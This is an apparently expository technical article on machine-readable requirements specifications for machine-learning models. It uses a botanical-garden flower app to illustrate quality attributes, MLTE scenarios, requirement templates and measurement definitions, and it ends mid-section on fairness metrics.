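# Machine-readable requirements specifications for machine-learning models

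## What a machine-readable requirements specification contains

A machine-readable requirements specification is a file or program that lists the properties a machine-learning model must have, how to measure each one, and which values are acceptable. Software can check stored test results against the list and produce a report. The idea comes from ordinary software engineering, where teams write down what a program must do before or while they build it. This is harder for a machine-learning model because its behaviour isn't written line by line by programmers. It comes from training, a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. In 2017 Breck, Cai and colleagues wrote in *The ML Test Score*, a testing guide drawn from practice at Google, that tests for models are hard to formulate because it is difficult to state in advance what a model should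 predict. A team building a flower identifier cannot write a rule that picks out a rose from its pixels, but it can state how often the model must recognise one, and many requirements on models take that form.

### The model, the component and the system

A model takes an input, such as an image represented as a grid of numbers, and returns an output, such as a list of scores, so it is of little use without other software around it. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the term ML component for the trained model together with the code that turns incoming data into model inputs and any code that converts the outputs into a form other software can use. The ML-enabled system is the whole product, which contains one or more of these components.

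A system-derived requirement is a requirement on the ML component that follows from the needs of the system around it. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank et al., 2023), which introduced an open-source process and Python toolkit called MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation) for testing models against agreed requirements, gives an example. Data scientists deliver a model that is accurate enough but predicts too slowly to be deployed. The limit on response time came from the product, and nobody had told the data scientists about it. An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

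Some properties belong only to the whole system. Lewis and colleagues give the example of co-existence, a product's capability to share a device with other software without harming that software. The developer of an ML component cannot test co-existence on the component alone, but can test whether the component stays within set limits on memory and time. Somebody with a view of the whole system has to work out those limits first.

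It is less clear how often developers test for such limits. Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they usually test, or should test, and received 128 answers. About 19% concerned accuracy and related measures, and about 6% concerned latency, the delay before a model answers. Lewis and colleagues interpret this as the overwhelming dominance of predictive quality, which is a strong claim to base on 19%. The question also did not separate what practitioners test from what they think they should test. The spread of the other answers is more informative, since most of the 44 properties came up only once or twice.

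### One requirement from start to finish

*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented app for visitors to a botanical garden. The app identifies a flower from a visitor's photograph and offers information about it. Some visitors borrow a small, inexpensive device from the garden, with a weak processor, 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space. These devices sometimes lose one of a picture's three colour channels, and visitors' photographs can be blurry. The app must also highlight the parts of the image that contributed most to the identification, as part of the educational experience.

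Each of these facts leads to a requirement on the model. The simplest is that the model must identify the flower correctly at least 90% of the time during normal operation, wherever in the garden a visitor takes the picture.

A property is a quality the model must have, also called a quality attribute. In the garden example, the property is correct identification regardless of location. Brower-Sinning and colleagues classify this as fairness, since the model should work equally well in every section of the garden. A requirement combines the property, the conditions under which it must hold (pictures from every section, normal operation), and the acceptable level (0.9). The specification is the recorded set of such requirements for one model.

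The next component is the measurement, a function that takes either the model and some test data or the model's outputs, and returns a value relevant to the property. For the flower app, the team collects photographs of flowers it has already identified, groups them by garden section, runs the model on them, and calculates the fraction the model gets right in each section. If the model gets 188 of 200 photographs from the rose garden right and 43 of 50 from the succulent garden, the measured values are 0.94 and 0.86. The evidence consists of these values and a record of the model version and photographs that produced them.

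A pass condition, which MLTE calls a validator, is a rule that turns evidence into a verdict. Here, the rule is that accuracy must be at least 0.9 in every section. The model fails because its accuracy in the succulent garden is below 0.9. If the team had pooled the photographs from all sections, the model would have scored 231 out of 250, or 0.924, and passed. "At least 90% of flowers identified correctly" could mean either calculation, so the rule has to specify which one the program runs.

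Besides pass or fail, a result can be undecided, for example if nobody has photographed the succulents yet. It can also be information for a person to judge, such as a highlighted image showing which petals influenced the model. The report then shows each result beside its requirement and the context of the test. To make this possible, someone must have recorded a link, called the binding, between the evidence and the requirement for a given model and given test data. Much of the argument over earlier tools is about their lack of a binding.

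### Degrees of machine-readability

Any text file is machine-readable in the weak sense that a computer can open it. Software can search for words in a planning-document sentence such as "the app should work everywhere in the garden", but it can do little else with it. *Metadata Representations for Queryable ML Model Zoos* (2022) describes the same problem in model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside models, whose question-and-answer prose is rich in information but hard for software to process.

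Structured fields give software more to work with. The flower requirement might look like this:

```
id: flower-01
property: correct identification in every garden section
conditions: visitor photographs, normal operation
test_data: garden-photos-v1
measurement: accuracy_by_section
pass_if: minimum >= 0.90
```

When requirements are stored in fields, a program can list every requirement that uses a given dataset, or reject a record with a blank field. Dey and Lee's template for data requirements, described in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025), makes fields for evidence and acceptance criteria mandatory for this reason. The meaning of the words in a field is harder for a program to check. In *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026), Arief, Khatim and colleagues describe a wording checker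 they built into VNVSPEC, their open-source framework for machine-readable verification and validation (V&V) specifications. They tested it by planting defects in 36 of their own requirements. The checker caught every missing acceptance criterion. When they appended the phrase "fast and user-friendly", it flagged 17 of the 36, and only because a rule against conjunctions matched the "and". It missed all 36 cases in which they added a second demand to a requirement that should have contained only one.

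The `pass_if` line becomes executable once `accuracy_by_section` names a real function and software can evaluate the comparison. In MLTE's user guide, for instance, the condition for an accuracy test is a Python expression that returns a pass for any value of 0.98 or more. An executable condition gives "acceptable" the same meaning for every reader, but its author still has to choose the threshold.

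A few requirements can also be written as logical formulas that software can prove. Arief and colleagues describe a requirement that a network's blur score for certain blurred medical images stay above 0.35 under any change to the pixels within a small limit. No finite number of test images could establish this, because the possible changes form a continuous range, but a verification program can calculate a bound on the score that covers all of them. The garden's 90% requirement can't be proved this way because a proof would need a formula for which pixel patterns show a rose, and the team is training a model because it has no such formula.

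### Records that resemble a specification

Machine-learning teams already keep several kinds of record, some of which look much like specifications. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each released model come with a one- or two-page record of who developed it, its intended uses, the data it was evaluated on, how it performed for different groups of people, and any caveats. A model card describes a model that already exists. It could accurately report 86% on succulents without giving software or a reader any way to tell that 86% is too low.

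Model cards still contain a lot of material that a requirements author would want. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) examined ten model cards and ten datasheets, the equivalent documents for datasets. In a sample they had picked for its quality, they judged an average of 83% of the sentences in the model cards relevant to requirements. But their criteria for relevance were broad, covering intended uses, capabilities and known limitations, and the sentences were descriptions rather than requirements. One card mentions that its model has 1.3 billion parameters. Rewritten in a requirements template, this became "The model shall be a 1.3B parameter Transformer model", which reads like a demand although the card only described what the developers had built. Two of the three templates had no natural way to express a limitation, such as that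 developers had tested a model only in English. *EvalCards* (2025) also notes that the original guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose models and provides no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

An experiment log is a record of training runs. The tracking component of MLflow, a widely used open-source tool, stores each run's parameters, code version, metrics and output files. If a team trains forty versions of the flower model, the log will hold forty accuracy figures, each of which could serve as evidence of whether that version meets its requirements. A benchmark score is narrower. It is one model's result on a shared test set, and it is useful for comparing that model with others. The flower model was trained on a public dataset of flower categories, and a high score on that dataset would reveal little about how the model handles a blurred photo of a cactus taken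 on a borrowed device.

Production-readiness checklists come closest, because they do set a standard. Breck and colleagues list 28 tests in four groups of seven, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with 6, 5, 6 and 1 scores 1. These points reward the practice of testing. One item calls for sufficient quality on all important slices of the data, which for the garden would mean each section, but the figure of 90% has to come from somewhere else. (The paper also uses "model specification" for the code and settings that define how to train a model, a different thing from a specification of requirements.)

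*Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) describes a checklist that Booking.com uses to grade its models. Each attribute on it has a full requirement and often a minimal one as well. Meeting the full requirement counts as a gap of 0, meeting only the minimal one as 1, and meeting neither as 2. With N attributes and a total gap of G, the quality score is 100 × (1 − G/2N), and a program writes the report. The entry for responsiveness, "Latency and throughput requirements are met", can be checked only if those requirements have already been written down, and they would belong in a specification.

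### Evidence without requirements

Maffey and colleagues built MLTE in response to three problems. The first was poor communication between data scientists and software engineers, who often work in separate teams or companies and discover one another's requirements only when they try to fit the parts together. The second was poor documentation, because the available formats described models and datasets but left out the requirements these had to fulfil. The third was limited support for evaluation. Engineers lacked an expressive way to encode what their system needed, and developers who wanted to test anything beyond standard accuracy on held-out data had to do much of the work by hand.

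Maffey and colleagues acknowledged that earlier tools were useful, but objected that the ML Test Score and Deepchecks, a Python library of ready-made tests, "do not associate the evidence they produce with requirements". They also said that the experiment trackers MLflow and Weights & Biases recorded metrics without connecting them to outcomes for the system.

The objection still applies to Deepchecks. According to its documentation, a developer can attach a condition to any check and get a pass, a fail or a warning, and the ready-made suites come with default conditions for most checks. Those default thresholds cannot have come from the botanical garden. The documentation describes no field for recording the requirement behind a threshold.

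MLflow does more than keep logs. Its validation code compares a model's metrics with fixed thresholds or a baseline model's results, and raises an error if a value falls short or is missing. This applies a pass condition to evidence. However, each threshold is attached to a metric name. A team could define metrics called `accuracy_roses` and `accuracy_succulents`, set both thresholds to 0.9, and correctly block the failing model, but a new colleague reading the code later would find no record of who asked for 0.9 or why.

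Outside machine learning, tools that link requirements to code are well established. Arief and colleagues compared VNVSPEC with four of them. According to the documentation, all four could make such links, but only two could import test results as evidence, one through an extension and the other through an experimental feature. Arief and colleagues write that, in practice, people still maintain the connection between high-level requirements and tests by hand, if at all. They add that none of the machine-learning work they cite defines a chain from requirement to metric to test result that software can check. MLTE, which they do not cite, is a counterexample because each of its test cases now has a place for a measurement, a threshold and a link to the negotiated requirement.

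In the car industry, Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing*, which sets out a process from the Automotive SPICE standard, calls for traceability in both directions between the requirements and the test approach, and between the test approach and the results. The 2023 objection therefore still holds for the popular machine-learning libraries, but no longer for every tool. Even a tool built to link requirements to tests may not check whether a model meets the requirements. In release 0.3.2 of VNVSPEC, the adapters for two common model libraries record a pass by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria, so each project has to supply that logic itself.

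## Naming a property and turning it into a testable requirement

A specification needs names for the properties it covers, and every reader should understand each name the same way. Software engineers usually take these names from a quality model, a structured list of the ways a product can be good or bad, with a definition of each.

### Quality models for software and for AI systems

The best-known quality model is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. Its current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Most of these have several parts. Performance efficiency, for example, covers time behaviour (response time and throughput), resource utilization (how much memory, storage and so on the product uses) and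 capacity (limits such as the number of simultaneous users).

A team can use the list as a vocabulary and as a checklist. If none of its twenty requirements concerns security, going down the list will reveal the gap. The standard supplies no numbers. It defines time behaviour as good if the product's response time and throughput "meet the requirements", so somebody still has to decide whether visitors to the botanical garden will wait two seconds for an answer or ten.

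ISO/IEC 25059 extends this model to AI systems. The first edition appeared in June 2023, and its unmodified European version, ISO/IEC (2024), followed a year later. It adds properties such as intervenability, which is how far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm, and functional adaptability, which is how well a system learns from new data or the results of its earlier actions. Under functional correctness, it notes that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026.

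Lewis and her co-authors object that ISO/IEC 25059 mixes properties of a system with properties of an ML component. The draft's table does mix them, listing learnability, user error protection and hazard warning alongside functional correctness and time behaviour. A data scientist with a trained flower model and a folder of photographs can measure how often the model is right and how long it takes, but not how easily visitors learn to use the app, because another team is building the app and it may not exist yet.

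This complaint is fair about the standard's usefulness to model developers, but less fair about the standard itself, which has "AI systems" in its title and was not presented as a list for components. Some of the definitions would still be hard to test at any level. The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its functional correctness "under any circumstances", which no set of tests can cover. Lewis and colleagues define a component's robustness as preserving functional correctness under specified fault modes or conditions. A team can list these, and for the garden the list would include blurred photographs and a missing colour channel.

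### A quality model for ML components

To build a model for components, Lewis and colleagues copied 163 quality attributes word for word from five sources. Three were the standards ISO/IEC 25010, ISO/IEC 25059 and ISO/IEC 25019, the last of which covers quality in use. The other two were an industrial framework from Booking.com and an academic study of practitioners. A literature search also found a third suitable study, but its published list was incomplete and its authors did not reply to a request for the rest.

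Four team members, two from software engineering and two from data science, wrote each attribute on a card and sorted the cards into groups with similar meanings. This left 80 groups. Each member then labelled every group according to where someone could test it:

- **Component:** a developer can test the attribute on the ML component.
- **System, with consequences for the component:** the attribute belongs to the system but places requirements on the component.
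- **System only:** a tester needs the whole system.

A group could carry both of the first two labels. Fairness did, because a developer can test it on the component and the system determines how fair the component has to be. After discussion, the team judged 44 groups testable on the component, and 40 of these also received requirements from the system. Another 25 groups placed requirements on the component but were not testable there, and 10 belonged to the system only. (These figures add up to 79, so the published counts are one group short.) Altogether, 65 groups, about four-fifths of the total, place requirements on the component, so a model developer has good reason to care about properties that only somebody else can test.

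The four did not agree at first. Lewis and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.539, a measure of how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the proportion of pairs of ratings that match and Pₑ is the proportion that would match if the raters had handed out the same mix of labels at random. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If half the pairs would have matched by chance, a kappa of 0.539 would mean that about 77% of them actually did. Researchers conventionally call this moderate agreement.

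Lewis and colleagues had not expected people from different backgrounds to agree closely, and they settled the differences through discussion. That is a sensible way to build a list, but the result is one team's consensus, and another team might decide differently. The four specialists' initial agreement was low even though they had written definitions, so a project team that never discusses where to test an attribute probably disagrees about it too.

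The team kept the 44 groups that a developer can test on the component, defined them, merged some and dropped others. The final model has 30 attributes in seven categories.

| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Behavior analysis | analyzability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | repeatability, reproducibility |
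| Continued operation | deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilization, robustness, time behavior |
| Maintenance and evolution | domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
| Responsible AI | compliance, economic risk consideration, fairness, health and safety risk consideration, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk consideration |
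| Security and privacy | privacy, resistance |

Some of the definitions separate properties that people often confuse, such as repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability means that a trained component gives equivalent results for equivalent inputs. Reproducibility means that repeating the training procedure on the same or similar data yields a model that works equivalently. A flower model could give the same answer to the same photograph every time even if retraining could not produce a model of the same quality. A team that asks for "consistent results" should say which property it wants.

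Other entries fit less well in a list of what Lewis and colleagues call testable properties of ML components. Economic risk consideration, for instance, is a component's capability to mitigate the risk of its results to someone's finances, job, reputation or other resources. The damage from a wrong result depends largely on how the rest of the system uses it. A wrong credit score is less dangerous if a bank employee reviews it than if it triggers an automatic refusal. MLTE's catalogue of reusable tests has at least one example for every attribute in the model. This shows that a developer can test something related to each attribute, but not that the test adequately measures it.

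### What practitioners thought of the list

The 22 practitioners who told Lewis and colleagues which properties they test also rated the 30 attributes for importance and difficulty of testing. They rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important. The five they rated least important were domain adaptability, portability, replaceability, reusability and explainability. They found resistance, a component's ability to withstand malicious use, the hardest to test, followed by resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. Resource utilization, retrainability, monitorability, reproducibility and time behavior seemed easiest to test.

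The rating for time behavior suggests that practitioners consider response time easy to test, yet only about 6% of the answers on testing practice concerned latency. Difficulty is therefore probably not what holds them back. Perhaps nobody tells them the response-time limit, as with the accurate but slow model described earlier, but the survey did not ask for reasons.

Ratings varied most for the Responsible AI category, which also received the most votes for "not important". Lewis and colleagues suggest that practitioners may see too little benefit for the effort in tests this difficult, or may assume that someone handles these matters during data collection. Practitioners ranked explainability near the bottom, but a general ranking settles little about what a particular project needs. The garden app has to show visitors which parts of a picture led to the identification, so a team that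 left out explainability because of its low rank would deliver the wrong product.

All 22 respondents agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes helps detect more problems, and more varied ones, earlier. Lewis and colleagues treat this as validation of their model, but it is weak evidence. They invited the participants, who came from a government technology centre, a research institute and one large company, and few engineers would dispute the statement. Just over half the participants had no familiarity with quality attributes or had only read about them. Nobody has compared the defects found by teams that use the model with those found by teams that don't. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and plan a larger evaluation and a user study.

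The survey is better evidence on coverage. Respondents named 44 properties and considered about 70% of them relevant to both traditional models and large language models. They linked a few mainly to language models, including confabulation (making up false information). The 30 attributes have no separate entry for confabulation, so a team would presumably have to write that requirement under functional correctness.

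### Co-existence, scalability and trustworthiness

Some attributes are hard to sort because they belong to the system but still affect the component. The clearest example is co-existence, the ability to share a device with other software without harming that software.

Suppose the garden's loaned devices also run a map. A developer can run the model beside the map to test co-existence, but this tests part of the system, and the result holds only for that map on that device. If the garden installs a larger map, the same model could start to cause trouble. Co-existence therefore still can't be tested on the component alone. The developer tests a memory limit instead, which is only as good as the estimate of how much memory the map and everything else on the device need.

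Scalability is more contentious. The four sorters unanimously considered it a system property and removed it in the first round, but it was among the ten properties survey respondents mentioned most, and some named it as missing from the quality model. Lewis and colleagues reply that a scalability test mostly tests the serving infrastructure and surrounding architecture. They place the component's contribution under time behavior (a faster model is easier to scale) and deployability (a team can run more copies of it). They add, correctly, that ISO/IEC 25059 does not list scalability among its AI-specific attributes. This carries little weight, because the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 added scalability for products in general and the draft of the new ISO/IEC 25059 includes it in its table.

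Their reply works if scalability means coping with ten thousand visitors at once, which depends on servers and networks. But people also use the word for how a model's running time grows with the size of its input, which a developer can measure without servers. In many language models, one step compares every piece of the text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work in that step. This growth is a property of the component, and a team could record it under time behavior, provided that the requirement names the input sizes. A developer who reads only "The model shall be scalable" can't tell which meaning the team has in mind or how far the model must scale.

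Trustworthiness got much further through the process. It was still among the 35 attributes that had names and definitions, so the team had accepted it as testable on the component. They removed it only during the final categorization, because they concluded it was a composite of several other attributes. The labels classify attributes only by where they can be tested, so they don't exclude a name that covers many things.

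A specification therefore has to replace "the model shall be trustworthy" with several requirements, perhaps on reliability, fairness and explainability. Meeting them all may not make the model trustworthy. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 describes trustworthiness partly as an ongoing process within an organization and partly as a set of requirements on emergent properties, which arise from a system's parts working together. On that view, a component could pass every test and still be part of an untrustworthy system.

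### From a name to a scenario

A property needs more than a name and a definition to become a testable requirement. Lewis and colleagues define resource utilization as a component's capability to use no more than the specified amount of resources, but this definition doesn't give the amount, the device, or the task. MLTE fills in these details with scenarios, a technique borrowed from software architecture. A scenario is a six-part description of a situation and the response required in it.

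MLTE's documentation includes a scenario for the garden's loaned devices. The table divides it into the six parts and shows how each part is used in a test.

| Part | Meaning | Flower app | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | what arrives at the model | a picture taken in the garden | data |
| Source | where it comes from | the flower identification app | data and context |
| Environment | the circumstances | normal operation, on a loaned device | context |
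| Artifact | what receives the stimulus | the model | the thing under test |
| Response | what should happen | the model runs on the device | measurement |
| Response measure | how to judge the response | no errors due to unavailable resources | condition |

The stimulus and source determine which data the tester should collect. If the app shrinks each photograph before passing it on, the test should use shrunken photographs, because the large originals would take up more memory than the model's inputs will in use. The environment determines where the test should run, which here is one of the loaned devices or a computer restricted to match it. Almost any model would pass on the data scientist's own workstation, which has perhaps a hundred times the memory. The response determines what to measure, here memory use, disk use and any errors while the model processes a picture. The response measure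 sets the pass condition.

Working through the parts also exposes what the original wording leaves out. The devices have "limited CPU power", but with no figure for speed, a model that took ten minutes per flower would satisfy the requirement. And 512 MB is the memory of the whole device, which the operating system, the app and any map have to share. This is the co-existence problem again. Suppose that these need 312 MB between them. The model's share is then 200 MB, and the team can write a stricter requirement:

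```
id: flower-02
property: resource utilization
stimulus: picture taken in the garden
source: flower identification app
environment: normal operation, loaned device, map running
artifact: flower model
response: identifies the flower
response_measure: peak memory <= 200 MB, no resource errors
```

A limit like this is useful before anyone has trained a model. Developers often store each of a model's internal numbers in four bytes, so a model with 50 million of them would fill the 200 MB before processing any pictures. The data scientists can rule that model out or plan to compress it. The missing figure for speed should go in a separate requirement under time behavior, so that a small but slow model fails only that requirement.

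Scenarios also work for properties unrelated to test data. For maintainability, the stimulus can be a request to change the component, the environment is development time, and the response measure is how long the change takes. The evidence would then come from the team's work records, and no program could produce it by running the model.

The 2024 paper that introduced the garden app reports feedback from MLTE users, who found the approach effective for testing beyond model performance and for identifying failures early in development. The feedback is qualitative and can't separate the effect of the six parts from the effect of getting data scientists and software engineers to discuss requirements at all, and the second effect could easily be larger.

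### The Negotiation Card

MLTE provides a form for that discussion, called the Negotiation Card. Its user guide recommends that product owners, software engineers, data scientists and anyone else involved meet with a facilitator and complete as much of the card as they can. They can leave gaps because the negotiation continues during model development.

The card has four parts. The first describes the system's goals, a metric and a baseline for each goal, who will use the results, and the risks of each kind of mistake. The second describes the datasets, with fields for their source, their labels and how people assigned them, the meaning of each data field, and any restrictions on use. The third covers the computing resources for training and using the model, the platform it will run on, and the form of its inputs and outputs. The fourth holds the system requirements, written as scenarios.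 It has a field for the quality attribute, which users choose from a fixed list, but none for the artifact, because here that is always the model.

Much of this information is background to the requirements, and the card's running example shows its value. A system must pick out the voice recordings that belong to a person of interest. The suggested metric is accuracy above 90%, against a baseline of roughly 60% for people matching voices. The listed risks are that a false alarm creates extra work for analysts and that a missed recording could deprive them of information crucial to an investigation.

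Together, these fields give reason to doubt accuracy as the metric. If one recording in a hundred belongs to the person of interest, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate. It beats both the target and the human baseline but misses every recording of that person. The team needs a separate requirement for how many of the person's recordings the model must find. The card doesn't prevent a team from choosing a bad metric, but it lists the risk of a miss a few lines below the metric, which gives someone in the meeting a chance to object.

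The card is only partly machine-readable. MLTE's *Creating a new Demo* shows the flower app's card stored as JSON and groups the tests by quality attribute, with one notebook for fairness, another for robustness and so on. When someone saves the card, MLTE gives each scenario an identifier that test cases can refer to. But the response measure is a phrase for people to read, such as "at most 5 seconds", so a developer has to write the limit again as code in a test case to run the check. If the limit on the card later changes to three seconds, someone has to remember to change the code too.

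### Templates for writing requirements

Scenarios compete with older ways of making requirements precise, three of which are widely used. EARS (the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax) consists of a few sentence patterns. The simplest is "The [system] shall [response]", and others add a trigger with "when", a lasting state with "while", or an unwanted event with "if … then". The device requirement would become, "While running on a loaned device, when the app submits a picture, the model shall identify the flower using at most 200 MB of memory." Rupp's template is similar but has more patterns and a wider choice of verbs, including "should" as well as "shall". Volere is a form with spaces for the requirement's description, the reason behind it, the person who asked for it, a fit criterion for judging whether a solution meets it, and any conflicting requirements.

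Peng and colleagues tested how much of the requirements-relevant content in their ten model cards and ten datasheets each format could express. EARS captured 37% to 79% of the relevant sentences in a document, and Rupp's template captured 41% to 80%. Some of Rupp's advantage came from its wider choice of verbs. One datasheet describes its images as "believed to be more representative" than those of earlier datasets, and the sentence loses that uncertainty when it has to use "shall".

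Peng and colleagues judged that Volere could hold everything. It can do so because it has room for material that isn't a requirement, such as risks, assumptions and open issues. Averaged across the twenty documents, their figures show that Volere captured 54% of the relevant sentences as requirements and the other 46% as external factors. EARS captured 61% as requirements, and Rupp's template captured 65%. The additional material is worth recording, but Volere's full coverage reflects the range of material it accepts more than how well it expresses requirements.

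Volere's categories, which predate machine learning, caused another problem. Restrictions on where training data may come from and on which evaluation metrics to use both ended up under "solution constraint", so a program could not search a specification for data requirements by category.

One researcher did all the extraction, and two colleagues each checked a tenth of it. In the first check they disagreed with 19 of 325 and 35 of 317 items, mostly over whether a sentence was relevant. After the team wrote down its criteria, they disagreed with only 10 and 17 of 331 items in a second sample, so the process was fairly consistent. However, the study measured how much existing text fits each format, not whether the resulting requirements were testable. "The model shall respond quickly" is a valid EARS sentence, but it sets no time limit to test against. Of the three formats, only Volere has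 a separate space for a criterion, and an author can fill it with something equally vague.

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, by some of the same researchers, combines these formats with MLTE's scenarios and applies them to data annotation (labelling examples). Annotation affects test results because accuracy measures how often the model's answers match the labels people assigned. If one annotator labels a rosebud as a rose and another marks it "no flower", the flower model will be marked wrong on some rosebuds depending on who labelled them.

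DARS has its own negotiation card, which the team that needs the data and the company that labels it fill in together. It also has a template for individual rules, each written in the form "When [stimulus], in [context], the annotator shall [action], with [constraint]". The template adds a reason, an acceptance criterion, a picture, and a link to the part of the card that the rule serves. It distinguishes standard cases from edge cases, which are rare but valid, and from exceptions, where the annotator should set the image aside.

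The worked example is an automatic braking system that has to tell pedestrians from riders. When a parked car hides half of a pedestrian, one annotator might draw a box around only the visible half and another around the whole body. A rule therefore requires the box to cover the full estimated extent of the body, including where the feet would be on the ground, because the software that predicts the pedestrian's path needs the point of contact. Another rule counts a person in a wheelchair as a rider with an extra label, since wheelchairs move more slowly than scooters. Both rules are system-derived requirements on data, because they come from what the braking system does with the labels rather than from the ordinary meaning of "pedestrian" or "rider".

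The method's developers evaluated it against a published list of 18 types of annotation error and their 44 root causes. They concluded that the card addresses 29 of the causes, the rule template addresses 18, and together they address at least one cause of every error type. They infer that many errors begin with poor agreement about the task, before annotation starts. This is plausible and fits MLTE's emphasis on negotiation. But the developers judged for themselves which causes the method addresses, and both the error list and the example come from the car industry. They acknowledge these limits and plan to try DARS in working annotation projects, where they could count the remaining errors.

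## Defining the measurement

A scenario gives a property a setting and a target, but the team still has to choose how to calculate the number it compares with the target. Two teams that agree on "at least 90% accuracy" can test the same model and get different values because they use different photographs, accept different answers as correct, or average differently.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The scores came from different evaluation harnesses, which are programs that put test questions to a model and mark its answers. HELM, which produced the 63.7, checked which answer letter the model wrote. lm-eval-harness, which produced the 48.8, at that time compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text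 of each answer. The model would have met a requirement of at least 60 on MMLU under HELM and failed it under lm-eval-harness.

### What the definition has to record

In the ISO/IEC 25020 series, which covers the measurement of software quality, the basic counts are called quality measure elements, the calculation that combines them is a measurement function, and the result is a quality measure. For the flower app, the elements are the number of correct identifications and the number of photographs, the measurement function is a division, and the quality measure is accuracy. Teams disagree mostly about how to produce the two counts and seldom about the division, so a specification has to define much more than the formula.

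| Item | Entry for the flower requirement | Another choice a team might make |
|---|---|---|
| Data and version | `garden-photos-v1`, with a checksum of the files | a later set with more blurred pictures |
| Population | visitors' photographs from every garden section | photographs by the garden's staff |
| Outcome counted | the model's first answer matches the botanist's label | the right species is among the first three answers |
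| Formula | correct answers divided by all photographs | leaving out photographs for which the model gives no answer |
| Aggregation | one value per section, then the lowest | one value for all photographs together |
| Direction | higher is better | an error rate, where lower is better |
| Units | fraction between 0 and 1 | percentage |
| Software and settings | versions of the model and test script, picture size after shrinking | full-size pictures |

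A specification needs to state a measurement's units and whether higher or lower values are better, because a program has no other source for this information. If the test script returns accuracy as a percentage, such as 92, and the limit is written as a fraction, such as 0.90, the comparison will pass any model that is right at least 0.9% of the time. To show why direction matters, Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a toxicity measure but poor on a measure of how many programming tasks a model solves.

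A dataset's name doesn't identify the data either. Batzner and colleagues reran three language models on fourteen HELM tests and compared the results with HELM's published ones, example by example. They couldn't compare results on the Entity-Matching test because the two runs had no examples in common. Both runs used the same HELM recipe, but the order of the rows had changed, so the software selected different examples. A checksum of the selected examples would have revealed the difference at once.

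The same exercise also revealed a problem with settings. On one reasoning test, HELM's published answers for the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the local rerun produced mostly wrong answers that scored slightly above zero. Batzner and colleagues attribute this to how the model was served. The zero was therefore not caused by poor reasoning, although the model probably does reason poorly.

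### Overall accuracy or the worst section

The earlier calculation for the flower app applied the 90% limit to each garden section separately, but the original wording is ambiguous. Brower-Sinning and colleagues' test condition requires that "total accuracy of the model across each garden population" reach 0.9. "Total" suggests one figure for the whole garden, and "each" one figure per section.

Suppose the test set has 800 photographs from the rose garden, of which the model gets 95% right, and 200 from the succulent garden, of which it gets 80% right. The model then gets 760 rose garden photographs and 160 succulent garden photographs right.

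| Calculation | Value | Against a limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs together: (760 + 160) / 1,000 | 0.92 | pass |
| Average of the two sections: (0.95 + 0.80) / 2 | 0.875 | fail |
| Worst section | 0.80 | fail |

The pooled figure depends on the mixture of photographs as well as on the model. If a share *w* of the photographs shows roses, pooled accuracy is

0.95*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*)

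which reaches 0.90 when *w* is two-thirds. A team with equal numbers from each section would get 0.875 and fail. It could then pass by photographing more roses, without changing the model at all.

Brower-Sinning and colleagues say that the number of images from each garden section should represent that section's population. This could mean that a section with twice as many plants should supply twice as many pictures. But visitors may spend half their time in a small succulent house, and then a test set that matches the plants will misjudge how often visitors get a right answer. For overall accuracy, the relevant population is the photographs people take.

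The per-section reading is probably the intended one. The requirement's full name is "Model Impartial to Photo Location", and the instructions require the tester to group the photographs by section, which would be pointless if the program used only the total. A weakness of the worst-section rule is that its result depends on how the garden is divided. If the model recognises 95% of the non-cactus succulents and 65% of the cacti, and the test has 100 photographs of each, then treating cacti as a separate section lowers the result from 0.80 to 0.65. Small sections also make the lowest value more erratic, since a few photographs can change it. A specification therefore has to name the sections as well as the rule for combining their results.

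### Which outcome a rate counts

Fairness measures for decisions about people are also easy to misread. Their formulas usually compare how often each group receives a "positive" outcome, and in a dataset "positive" often means whichever class the developer coded as 1. That class may be illness, fraud or an unpaid loan rather than something good, as "positive" means in everyday language.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that anyone can recalculate. It adapts OSCAL, a US government format for recording security controls, to checks on AI systems, and tests the adapted format on a credit-scoring model trained on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 applicants. One check measures gender disparate impact, the ratio between the rates at which women and men receive an outcome. Its limit of 0.80 comes from the four-fifths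 rule in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, it counts as a warning of discrimination if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

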